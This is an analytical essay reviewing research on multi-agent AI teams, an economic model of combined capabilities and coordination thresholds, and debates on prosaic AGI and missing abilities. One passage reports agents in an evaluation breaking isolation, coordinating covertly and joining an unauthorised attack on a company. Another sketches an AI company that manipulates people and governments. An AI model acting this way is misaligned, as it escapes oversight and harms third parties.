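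In *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic model that treats coordination as an ability in its own right, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) write that uncoordinated agents amplify errors by up to 17.2 times. Kim and colleagues estimate this factor from records of the agents' work, and it reflects how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how much more often teams fail. Measured by failed tasks, the factor is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of the time and single agents 53 per cent, a ratio of 1.18. The 17-fold measure also doesn't predict success to a statistically significant degree once the equation includes the other measures of coordination.

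The breakdown by type of error is more helpful. Single agents left out information they had already established in roughly 16 to 25 per cent of cases. Centralised teams did so in 8 per cent, presumably because the orchestrator kept track of it. But teams also make errors that a lone agent can't, such as misreading another agent's message or giving two agents the same job. The rate of these errors was 1.8 per cent in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams, which have both an orchestrator and side conversations between agents. Combining the two made the teams harder to run without making them more successful.

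### Copies instead of specialists

This experiment tests only part of the patchwork hypothesis. In the main comparison, the agents in each team had different roles but ran on the same model with the same tools, so they had the same skills. The financial gain therefore came from reading more sources in parallel, not from combining skills that only some agents had.

Kim and colleagues also tried 13 mixed teams on web browsing. Centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams with only strong ones, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, largely because of their stronger members. In one exception, a weak Anthropic model directing strong ones reached 42 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for an all-strong team. In general, the workers' ability mattered more than the orchestrator's.

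The models in these mixtures still aren't specialists. A weaker general model is unlikely to be much better than a strong one at anything except price, so adding it is like adding a junior employee to a senior team. Kim and colleagues leave the study of teams of models trained for different fields to future research. A proper test of the patchwork hypothesis would give each agent skills or access that the others lack, and compare the team with a single agent that has all of those skills and all of that access.

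A related difficulty is that Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to have conflicting aims, but they also expect general ability to come from complementary skills. Copies of one model share the same gaps, as the planner and critic in Drexler's open agency might. Different tools and harnesses can only partly make up for these gaps.

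### How agent teams fail

Mert Cemri and colleagues studied failures directly in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to Kim and colleagues, the study found 14 ways such systems fail, and two people using the list to classify the same failures would usually agree. The failures fall into three groups: badly specified tasks, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking.

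All three could occur in the financial report. Agent A might not tell C which financial year it wants. C might send revenue in thousands of dollars, and D might read the figures as millions. A might then accept a growth rate of several thousand per cent because no agent was assigned to check it. These are failures of integration in the strict sense, because each agent would have done something reasonable with what it received, and testing the agents one at a time might not reveal the problem.

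According to Imas and colleagues, Cemri's team found that multi-agent systems failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks. These rates mean little unless we know how often a single agent would have failed on the same tasks. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, single agents failed 53 per cent of the time, which is within that range. The list of causes is more useful, because a developer can address each one. For example, a standard format for figures would have prevented the confusion between thousands and millions.

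### Returns to larger teams

According to Imas and colleagues, the philosopher Toby Ord's *Swarm Scaling* (2026) estimates that a team's output grows roughly as $N^{\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of agents and $\gamma$ is between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling a team then increases its output by about 40 to 60 per cent, and a hundred agents produce only 9 to 23 times as much as one. Ord also found that adding agents yields roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer.

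This suggests that a user with a fixed budget should prefer one agent that thinks for a long time, but only until its progress slows. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures this slowdown with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If someone makes eleven independent attempts at a task with the same method, the best attempt is ten times as likely to be among the first ten as to be the eleventh, so making ten times as many attempts is worth exactly 400 points. Across four benchmarks, a long run eventually lost any lasting advantage over this rate of 400 points per tenfold increase, so beyond a certain point it is better to start another session than to extend the current one.

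Agents can do better when they communicate than when they work separately. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) used up to 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. When the copies worked separately, the first 20 produced between 60 and 94 per cent of the gain available from about 100. Teams kept improving for longer, and between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the score by 1.27 per cent in teams, compared with 0.64 per cent for separate agents. Several medium-sized teams did better than either 100 separate agents or a single team of 100.

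At equal cost, teams of ten small models also overtook agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model. This is the best experimental support for the claim that many cheap agents can replace an expensive one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it prices the small models by computing time and GPT-5.6 Sol by what OpenAI charges for tokens, which presumably includes a profit. The small agents were again copies, so they competed on price and numbers without contributing different skills.

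How much this matters depends on what the extra agents are for. Ramez Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* argues that they mostly provide speed, and that their contribution to solving harder problems diminishes very quickly. Imas and colleagues point out that Ord's estimate ignores speed, which can be valuable. If a hundred agents finish in a day what one agent would finish in a fortnight, a company facing a deadline may be willing to pay for the waste. For patchwork AGI, the relevant gain is in what the group can do at all, and if Naam is right, large teams of similar agents gain little over small ones in that respect.

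### Agents that learn to cooperate

Kim and colleagues built their teams by giving ordinary models instructions about their roles. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that this approach wouldn't last, and OpenAI has since moved away from it. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue shared objectives. The agents then organise themselves according to the task. Training single models on pairs of skills made them better at combining those skills, so training in teams may well help groups in a similar way. The losses that Kim and colleagues found may therefore exaggerate how badly future teams will perform.

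Coordination among agents isn't easy to train. Imas and colleagues cite an interview in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that agents trained to work together readily settle into working independently. He attributed less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs to coordination, and the rest to single agents that can work for longer.

The clearest demonstration of coordination was unintended. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July, and that many of them had joined an unauthorised attack on another company. This shows that large numbers of agents can find one another, divide up work and act together without being told to. It doesn't show general intelligence, because the agents worked in only one field and nobody established that the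 group could do a wide range of tasks its members couldn't. According to Imas and colleagues, the agents also shared false beliefs about how the evaluation would grade them, so their messages had spread a mistake instead of correcting it.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is a better candidate for a group that can do more than its members can individually. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the group that produced the proof had around 10,000 agents running at once. But OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another. By Tomašev and colleagues' rule, people were doing much of the coordination. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent either, so how much using a group helped is unknown. In the largest comparison of fixed teams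 that *Avalon-M1* mentions, Anthropic ran teams of one to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. Scores rose with team size, but the gains shrank as teams grew.

*Danus* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research and gives some idea of what large groups add. Adding workers failed at first because they all edited the same draft of a proof and interfered with one another. The developers then split the proof into separate facts that single workers could own and verify. In one run, seven workers established 3,157 facts in five days, and the final theorem needed 664 of them. The rest came from approaches that led elsewhere, and groups are good at searching this widely. But when a solution needed an idea that no single call to the model would propose, extra workers accumulated shallow results without getting closer to a solution.

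## Imas, Koh and Legg's model of combined capabilities

Most experiments on agent teams make it hard to tell whether a team did well because its members had complementary skills or because they worked together efficiently. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas and colleagues represent these two factors with separate numbers and work out when a combination of agents, human or artificial, outperforms its members. Their main example uses invented numbers, so it illustrates what follows from certain assumptions and doesn't measure how well real teams perform.

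### Coders and writers

Each agent has a capability vector, which in the example contains numbers for coding, writing and coordination. Six coders have 9 for coding and 1 for writing, six writers have 1 for coding and 9 for writing, and all twelve have 0.75 for coordination. Two coordinators have only 1 for both coding and writing, but 0.97 for coordination.

A team's competence $L$ is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills $\bar{y}_1$ and $\bar{y}_2$:

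$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}.$$

A coder working alone has competence $2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8$, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of each has average skills of (5, 5) and competence of 5, even though no member's skills have improved. The team does better because the harmonic mean depends mostly on the weaker skill, and each kind of specialist makes up for the other's weakness. Imas and colleagues call this effect mosaic intelligence.

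The capability envelope is the set of average profiles that teams drawn from a given group of agents can have. On a chart with coding on one axis and writing on the other, the average profiles of teams of coders and writers lie on the straight line between the coders' profile, (9, 1), and the writers' profile, (1, 9). A team with three coders for every writer has an average profile of (7, 3) and a competence of 4.2. Adding the coordinators expands the envelope from this line to a triangle.

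A team's score in each skill is an average of its members' scores, so combining workers can fill gaps but can't raise the best score in any one skill. No team in this economy has a coding skill above 9. Combination also can't supply a skill that everyone lacks, and the coverage assumption fails when the work requires such a skill. For example, if the work required a third skill and every coder and writer had only 0.1 of it, the balanced team's competence would fall from 5 to about 0.29, and no other mix of the two would do better.

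### The best size for a team

The output of each worker in a team of $m$ people with average coordination $c$ is

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{1.75m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{c} \times \frac{1}{1+m}.$$

The exponential factor is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly in small teams and then levels off. The next factor represents workers building on what their colleagues produce, and the last represents the strain on their attention as the team grows. For large teams, total output grows roughly as $m^c$, so coordination, $c$, measures returns to scale. When $c$ is 0.75, doubling a large team raises its output by about 68 per cent.

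When coordination is below 1, output per worker peaks at a particular size. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1,$$

which is 6 when $c$ is 0.75. At that size, six coders produce 5.0 units each, whereas three coders and three writers produce 13.8 each. A coder alone produces 3.6. Of the nearly fourfold increase from 3.6 to 13.8, team size contributes a factor of about 1.4 and the mix of skills a factor of 2.8.

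Exceeding the best size reduces output only slightly in this example. One firm of twelve specialists produces 159 units, 4 per cent less than the 165 from two firms of six.

Testing agents one at a time can understate how much coordinators contribute. A coordinator working alone produces only 2.3 units, the least of any agent. Adding one to a balanced team of six raises total output by 8.3 units, from 82.7 to 91.0, mostly by making the specialists more productive. Output per worker falls slightly, from 13.8 to 13.0.

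### Adding an AI with balanced skills

Suppose firms can also use an AI with skills of (3, 3) and the same coordination as the specialists, 0.75. Its competence is 3, which is higher than any individual human's and well above the average of 1.69 for humans working alone. But six copies of it produce 8.3 units each, while the mixed human team still produces 13.8. An AI can therefore outperform every person individually and still produce less than a team of those people.

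More copies don't help with this, because the average of identical profiles is the same profile. The envelope of a million copies is a single point at (3, 3, 0.75). Copies share the same weaknesses, but they can still divide work among themselves, so six produce more per copy than one does.

Combining different AI models can widen the envelope. Suppose one AI has skills of (7, 1) and another has (1, 7). Each has a competence of 1.75 alone, so an evaluator who tested them separately would rate both well below the balanced AI. An equal mix of the two has a competence of 4 and beats the balanced AI. This mix is about the simplest formal version of a patchwork AGI. Imas and colleagues include specialised AI models in their definition of the envelope, but firms in the rest of their model can rent only one type of AI, so they don't work out what would happen in a market of different AI specialists,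 the case Tomašev and colleagues care about most.

People can also widen an AI's envelope. A team of one coder and three copies of the (3, 3) AI has average skills of (4.5, 2.5) and a competence of 3.2, which is higher than that of the coder or the AI alone. If coordination is equal, adding a small share of a new member to a balanced team raises the team's competence whenever the ordinary average of that member's two skills exceeds the team's level. The coder's skills average 5, so she improves a team of AIs at level 3 but not one at level 6.

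Copies can also beat the human team by coordinating better, even if their skills stay worse:

| AI's skill in both tasks | Coordination needed to match the mixed human team |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 0.85 |
| 3 | about 0.95 |
| below 2.4 | above 1 |

The result for the (3, 3) AI therefore depends on its coordination being roughly human. In a later example, Imas and colleagues give an AI with the same skills a coordination of 0.96. A firm of about 43 copies of that AI would produce 14.3 units per copy, slightly more than the human team. In a compositional model, better integration can make up for weaker components, up to a limit.

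### Coordination above 1

The best firm size grows rapidly as coordination approaches 1, from 34 at 0.95 to 174 at 0.99. At exactly 1, output per worker keeps rising with size but never passes about 5.75 times the team's competence. Above 1, output per worker rises with size without limit. Imas and colleagues call agents above this threshold supercooperative.

They argue that people stay below the threshold because human attention is limited, much of what people know is hard to put into words, and employees have their own careers to think about. Copies of one AI have identical weights, can pass on their entire working state and can share an objective. However, current agents appear to be far below the threshold. Imas and colleagues use Toby Ord's estimate of 0.48 to 0.68, which gives a best size of two to four copies in the formula above.

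Crossing the threshold would at first matter less than the lack of a ceiling suggests. In a large firm, doubling output per worker requires making the firm $2^{1/(c-1)}$ times larger, where $c$ is coordination. That is about three times larger when coordination is 1.60, but about a million times larger when it is 1.05. The sharp change that Imas and colleagues describe, from many small firms to one giant AI firm, strictly occurs only as the market becomes infinitely large. In a finite market, demand eventually runs out, and better coordination can then shrink the giant firm because fewer copies can supply everyone. They also expect regulation, competing AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to hinder the shift to one giant firm.

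### Four regimes

The two numbers divide AI systems into four regimes:

- Minimal AGI at least matches the average person working alone in competence and coordination, but isn't better than the best human at every task and has coordination below 1.
- Supercompetent AI is better than every human at both tasks but has coordination of 1 or less.
- Supercooperative AI has coordination above 1 but isn't better than the best human at every task.
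- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is better than every human at both tasks and in coordination, and its coordination is above 1.

Imas and colleagues calculate what would happen to the fourteen people in each regime. Firms can sell to a large market, where one firm's output hardly affects prices, or to a small one that quickly fills up. Running one copy of the AI costs 1, and a person who doesn't take a job gets 0.25 from other activities.

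| | AI's task skills | AI's coordination | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | Coordinators in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 2 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | about 1 |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the model, minimal AGI lowers wages by about 30 per cent for specialists and 46 per cent for coordinators but puts no one out of work. Wages fall because cheap copies increase supply and push down the price of what people produce. Raising the AI's skills from 1.69 to 12 makes each copy seven times as productive, but the best AI firm still has about seven copies. At this higher skill level, coordinators earn more than specialists because they improve the output of very capable machines. Once the AI coordinates better than they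 do, coordinators lose that advantage and are the first to lose their jobs.

All twelve specialists keep working in every row, but this depends on their willingness to work for far less than a copy costs. When Imas and colleagues raise the value of not working from 0.25 to 1, an AI with skills of only 4 replaces all twelve at once as its coordination passes about 0.85. They say the ASI row describes conditions near the threshold, not what would happen if ASI kept improving.

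The regime name "minimal AGI" has a different definition in the general version of the model, where it means an AI whose profile lies inside the human envelope. The AI in the table passes the comparison with individual humans, but it wouldn't pass this comparison with teams, because a human team with average skills of 1.69 would consist mostly of coordinators and have coordination of about 0.93, not 0.78.

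The regimes also classify each agent by its own profile, regardless of what a group of copies can produce. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a route to superintelligence in which many AGI agents combine into a larger whole, either through a market or under central control. If those agents coordinated extremely well but had modest individual skills, each would be supercooperative in Imas and colleagues' terms, even if the group could outperform every human organisation.

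### Averages and the division of labour

The competence formula averages everyone's skills, as if coders and writers shared both jobs equally. A sensible manager would assign the coders to coding and the writers to writing. Imas and colleagues compare their model with a standard economic model in which agents divide their time among tasks and a firm can assign them to what they do best. The example can be reworked using the standard model, with the same units but without the effects of team size.

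| | Average skills | Best division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| AI with (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Coders and writers in equal numbers | 5 | 9 |

The lone coder does best by spending a quarter of her time on code and the rest on writing, where she is slow. The AI gains nothing because it is equally good at both. The mixed team nearly doubles its competence, and an AI would need skills of 9 in both tasks, instead of 5, to match it. In this case averaging understates the value of combination.

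In other kinds of work, a group's performance can differ from its members' average in different ways. In a search for a proof, one member's success may be enough, so a group of one brilliant mathematician and nine beginners could do as well as she would alone, despite its low average. When each step depends on earlier ones, one careless member can ruin everyone's work, even if the group's average is high.

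### Skills as substitutes or bottlenecks

The choice of the harmonic mean is just as important. The harmonic mean belongs to the family of averages that Fourati used to penalise gaps in an AI's abilities. The next table applies four averages from that family to the same agents.

| Rule | Coder alone | AI with (3, 3) | Three coders, three writers | Five coders, one writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
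| Geometric mean | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 3 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.3 |

The balanced team scores 5 under every rule, so its advantage depends entirely on how low its members score alone. With the arithmetic mean, skills are substitutes. A coder scores 5 alone, so mixing coders with writers gains nothing, and the AI is worse than either specialist. With the geometric mean, the coder and the AI tie. The AI beats each specialist but loses to their team only if the rule penalizes weaknesses more than the geometric mean does.

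Under the minimum, the result depends only on the weakest skill. Combination then brings the largest gain, from 1 to 5, but the team also needs the right proportion of coders to writers. Five coders and one writer would still beat the AI under the harmonic mean but would lose to it under the minimum.

The right rule depends on the work. A software product with an unreadable manual may be nearly useless, which is close to the minimum. An agency that sells programs to some customers and articles to others can make up for poor articles with good programs, which is close to the arithmetic mean. Imas and colleagues justify the harmonic mean by citing economic work on weak links in production, and their general version assumes that a skill becomes less valuable as a firm gets more of it, which rules out the arithmetic mean. The model therefore explains how complementary skills produce a gain but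 can't show that the skills in a particular job are complementary.

### A single number for coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg's model gives each agent one coordination number and averages them across the team. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams using the same AI models did much better than single agents in financial analysis and much worse in planning. One number per AI model can't describe both results unless it changes with the task. Coordination may also depend on which agents work together, since two agents that share a file format could cooperate easily with each other but badly with the rest.

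Imas and colleagues acknowledge that their number summarises the effects of coordination without explaining what causes it. They propose measuring this number by adding identical copies, holding the computation for each copy fixed, and recording how output grows. This would be much better than assuming a value, though the result would apply only to the tasks tested.

They also call the output formula a little "ad hoc". The constant 1.75 has no empirical basis. The best human team would have three members if the constant were 1, and eleven if it were 3. The comparison between coders and mixed teams doesn't depend on this constant, because both have the same coordination and so the same best size. The threshold at 1 doesn't depend on it either, since the general version requires only that the output of very large firms grows as some power of their size.

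### Forecasts and responses

Imas and colleagues say repeatedly that their scenarios are "not empirical forecasts but outcomes based on the model's assumptions". They are less cautious in their announcements. In a note on Substack, Imas writes that AI will probably affect wages before employment or market structure. In a companion essay in *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) present coordination thresholds as the trigger for economic transformation.

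The evidence in their paper only partly fits the claim about wages. They cite studies in which junior employment in exposed occupations fell by 7.7 to 19 per cent, while starting wages fell by 4.2 per cent. Those studies used different data, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't fit a pattern in which pay falls first and jobs follow later. The data on start-ups built around AI support the model better. These start-ups employ about 25 per cent fewer people than similar firms, as one would expect if AI's competence had improved more than its coordination, although they may be small for other reasons.

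Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) points out that the work comes from a company that sells AI. It also reports a test of 100 people in six fields, in which doing well in one field did little to predict doing well in the others, and pairs with complementary skills did 32 per cent better than random pairs. In the example of the coders and writers, random pairs of the twelve specialists would have an average competence of about 3.5, and deliberately mixed pairs would do 41 per cent better. The two percentages are similar, so the invented skills don't seem wildly exaggerated. But if the 32 per cent comes from adding up individual scores, it doesn't measure how well the pairs would have worked together.

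Kettmajer (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale, "Prima dei posti di lavoro a cadere saranno gli stipendi"*, finds hope in mosaic intelligence. He argues that people still have abilities that machines lack, such as noticing one another's mistakes, helping and listening. In Imas, Koh and Legg's model, though, most of those abilities are part of coordination, and coordinators depend on them most. Half of the coordinators are out of work in the supercooperative regime, and all of them are out of work under ASI.

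## Christiano's prosaic AGI and the possibility of a missing ingredient

In Imas, Koh and Legg's model, a team can't supply a skill that all its members lack. Likewise, combining present AI systems won't produce human-level AI if that requires an ability none of them has. Researchers disagree about whether such an ability is missing and, if so, what it is. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that, without waiting for an answer, his field should prepare for the possibility that nothing fundamental is missing, even if that was unlikely.

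### A case worth preparing for

In *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), Christiano defines prosaic AGI as a system that can replicate human behaviour but involves no qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would build it with learning algorithms similar to existing ones, more data and computing power, and extensive adjustment. He put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent. He saw no convincing argument against it, and over the previous 30 years such methods had done surprisingly well compared with programs based on a theory of how to think.

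The prospect of prosaic AGI worried Christiano because developers would probably use reinforcement learning, and nobody knew how to turn human wishes into a reward. His example is an automated company that learns to maximise profit. While it is weak, the law can control it and people benefit from its cheap goods. A far more capable company might manipulate people and influence governments, and its shareholders would benefit only while they controlled its computers and its reward.

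Christiano wanted prosaic AGI to be the largest focus of research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He thought a 10 per cent chance that AGI would be prosaic was large enough to matter. If AGI needed a new idea, its developers would probably still use many present techniques and so face some of the same problems. He also thought that alignment work mattered most if powerful AI arrived soon, which is when it was most likely to be prosaic. He guessed that an hour of such work was worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later.

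These are all reasons to prepare for prosaic AGI, but only some are reasons to expect it. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving early in prosaic form and a 90 per cent chance of arriving later in some other form. With Christiano's weight of ten, the early case counts for 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the later one for 0.9. The early case deserves slightly more than half of the effort, although the later case is nine times as likely. Someone who saw only how the researchers divided their time might wrongly conclude that they expected prosaic AGI.

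The same distinction applies to compositional models. A government may reasonably plan for an AI system that combines today's abilities, because such a system could arrive soon and do harm, without predicting that advanced AI will take that form.

Prosaic AGI differs somewhat from a compositional model. Christiano assumes that the methods stay familiar, but a familiar method with more computing power may produce an ability that no system has yet shown. A compositional model assumes that the abilities already exist, whatever methods produced them. Progress since 2016 has mostly followed the pattern Christiano described. Language models acquired abilities that nobody could have listed as components when he wrote, through training that most researchers would recognise as an extension of existing methods.

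### What advance knowledge is worth

Christiano responds to the objection that safety researchers should wait until they know what AGI will look like. He puts an upper bound on how much that knowledge would help. In the least favourable case, each possible architecture needs a completely different safety method. Let $p$ be the probability of the most likely architecture. A team that works only on that architecture has probability $p$ of being right, so on average a share $p$ of its work is useful. If the team had known the architecture in advance, all of its work would have been useful, so the knowledge speeds it up by a factor of at most $1/p$. If $p$ is 25 per cent, the speed-up is at most fourfold.

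The gain is smaller if some work on the wrong architecture is still useful. When a share $r$ of it carries over, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{p + (1-p)r},$$

which is only 1.6 when $p$ is 25 per cent and $r$ is a half.

Waiting also leaves less time for useful work. Suppose AGI is 12 years away and its architecture will become clear two years before it arrives. A team that waits until then gets two useful years. A team that starts now on a guess with a 25 per cent chance of being right, and changes course if the guess proves wrong, averages 2.5 useful years from the first ten, plus the last two, for a total of 4.5.

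The bound is only an average, so a team that guesses wrong may gain nothing from ten years' work. It is also not very reassuring if $p$ is small. With 20 equally likely architectures, for example, advance knowledge could be worth a factor of 20. Christiano thinks the details that matter most are large-scale choices with few options, but someone who expects a paradigm shift would say the right option probably hasn't been identified yet.

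### DeepMind's assumption about the current paradigm

Google DeepMind now bases its approach to preventing severe harm from AI on much the same assumption. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future.

They define the paradigm broadly, as increasing computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into abilities, and inventing algorithms that do this more efficiently. They also include the tools and harnesses that developers build around models.

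The assumption would be false if progress within the paradigm slowed to a crawl before AI became dangerous, or if a new paradigm replaced it. Against the possibility of such a wall, Shah and colleagues make three claims about the inputs to AI:

- More computation, more data and better algorithms have driven past progress.
- All three can plausibly keep growing at historical rates until about 2030.
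- Growth in these inputs will probably keep producing more capable systems.

The evidence for the first claim is strong. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and for language models, the amount needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Shah and colleagues base the second claim on a study of whether a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. It examined electricity, chips, data and the time signals take to pass through a network, and found that none of them would necessarily prevent such a run. The third claim is an extrapolation, and Shah and colleagues are less certain of it.

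Shah and colleagues also doubt that a new paradigm will soon take over. Companies have already bought equipment and trained staff for the current one, and will have less reason to fund alternatives while it keeps improving. They know of no alternative that comes close to its results. They concede that rising costs could lead investors to fund alternatives. The cost of training leading models grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, and at that rate a training run would cost about 80 times as much after five years.

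This shows that companies have the means and the incentive to keep using present methods, but little of it shows that those methods can reach every human ability. The first point is enough for Shah and colleagues, who want safety measures that a company could apply at short notice if powerful AI arrived by 2030. Some of their reasoning is openly practical, since planning safety measures requires some picture of how developers will build AI.

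The two ways of being wrong would have very different consequences. If progress stalls, much of the safety work loses its relevance, but much of the danger also goes away. If a new paradigm takes over, the danger remains but many of the plans no longer fit, and Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach.

### Extensions and paradigm shifts

*From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, seems to say the opposite. It reports a "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm is insufficient for human-level AGI, but it cites no survey, so the phrase is best read as the impression of 14 well-placed researchers.

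Most of the apparent conflict comes from the definitions. In the paper, the current paradigm refers specifically to training a large transformer (the network design behind today's language models) on human data, refining it in several stages, fixing its weights, and then adding reasoning, retrieval and tools. The missing ingredients include much longer context, continual learning, and training for reliable decisions in interactive settings. Large research communities already work on all of these with leading models, so the paper counts them as evolutions or extensions of the paradigm. It reserves "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes.

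The two papers share three co-authors, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Applying their definitions to some proposed changes shows how both papers can be right.

| Proposed change | Shah and colleagues' definition | *From AGI to ASI* |
|---|---|---|
| Better harness or tools | Current paradigm | Current paradigm |
| Continual learning | Current paradigm | Extension |
| Learned world models | Current paradigm | Extension or shift |
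| Reinforcement learning in place of pre-training on human data | Current paradigm | Shift |
| Systems that make little use of learning | New paradigm | Not discussed |

*From AGI to ASI* describes world models both as a research direction within the present paradigm and as a possible result of leaving it. Whether a world model counts as a new paradigm evidently depends on how a developer adds it as well as on what it does. In many arguments over whether AI needs a new paradigm, the two sides could end up agreeing about which research to do next.

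For a compositional model, needing an extension of current methods can be as serious as needing a paradigm shift. If no system can learn continually at the required level, the existence assumption fails, whether the remedy is a small change to the training process or a new kind of network. The difference matters for forecasting because researchers can follow progress on an extension, since they know who is working on it and what the early results look like. *From AGI to ASI* calls the effects of paradigm shifts "near impossible" to predict and says such shifts should occur mainly when extensions stop working. Their absence from a forecast is not evidence that they won't happen.

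### Hassabis's list

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, lists several abilities that AI still lacks and gives a short timeline for AGI. According to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, in January 2025 he named reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a plan into steps and those steps into smaller ones. He also wanted systems that performed consistently and could invent scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. Later that year he mentioned continual learning and world models. In an April 2026 interview, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he listed continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency.

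Fifteen months of rapid progress had therefore removed less from the list than one might expect. Hassabis keeps reasoning on it because models that solve difficult mathematical problems still make elementary mistakes, whereas Aguirre considers reasoning essentially solved. They may well agree about what the models can do and disagree only about how consistently a system must reason to count as able to reason.

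In October 2026, Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years. That is almost the same date range as his January 2025 forecast of three to five years, which gives 2028 to 2030. Tom's Guide treats the latest estimate as a marked change because he told Axios in December 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) also notes that outlets report his earlier forecasts differently. His latest estimate therefore isn't clear evidence that the gaps are closing faster than he once thought.

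In an interview that Transformer quotes, he gave roughly a 50 per cent chance that "one or two big ideas" remain to be found, and otherwise expected existing techniques with some innovation to be enough. If he also expects AGI by 2029, he must think researchers would find those ideas quickly. According to the forum post, this confidence is hard to justify because the problems on his list are decades old. The warning is reasonable, but the age of a problem is a poor guide to when it will be solved. Neural networks also existed for decades before computers became fast enough to make them useful.

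Hassabis has suggested testing for scientific invention by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test is attractive because the answer couldn't be in the training data if the developers had excluded all later material. It would be hard to run, however, because far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern training collection contains. A failure might only show that the system had too little training data.

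OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes problem comes close to this ability but doesn't settle the matter. According to Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*, Hassabis replied that the mathematics people develop on the way to a solution is sometimes more valuable than the solution, and that in physics, chemistry and biology somebody still has to check a hypothesis by experiment. In those fields, a compositional model of an AI scientist needs a laboratory among its components, and a faster AI doesn't by itself speed up the laboratory's work.

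### LeCun and the search for other foundations

Yann LeCun, who helped invent modern deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks language models lack something fundamental. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he said at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026 that they are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers them a dead end. He had left Meta to build world models at his start-up, AMI Labs.

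LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). It compresses what it observes into an abstract description, then predicts how that description will change, rather than predicting text or pixels directly. If a glass slides off a table, JEPA should predict that the glass will fall and probably break, without predicting the shape of every fragment. According to Transformer, a robot using one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

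One of LeCun's arguments compares the amount of data a language model and a child take in. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives the figures. A language model might learn from 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives roughly two megabytes of visual information a second, which comes to more than 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that a small child has taken in as much data as a leading model, and has learned from it how the physical world behaves.

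The comparison is a good reason to train AI on more than text, but weak evidence that text can't be enough. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child born blind receives almost none of this visual data and still learns to reason, plan and talk. Learning from experience also doesn't guarantee efficient learning. Waymo's driving system has practised for more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, far more than any human driver needs.

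Experiments on whether language models form world models by themselves have given mixed results. Transformer describes one from 2022, in which researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it the board or explaining the rules. They found that the model represented the board in its internal activity and used that representation to choose moves. In a later study, a model learned to give almost flawless driving directions in New York, but its internal map contained impossible routes. A network can therefore predict well with a sound or a poor model of its world, and testing only its ordinary answers might not reveal which it has.

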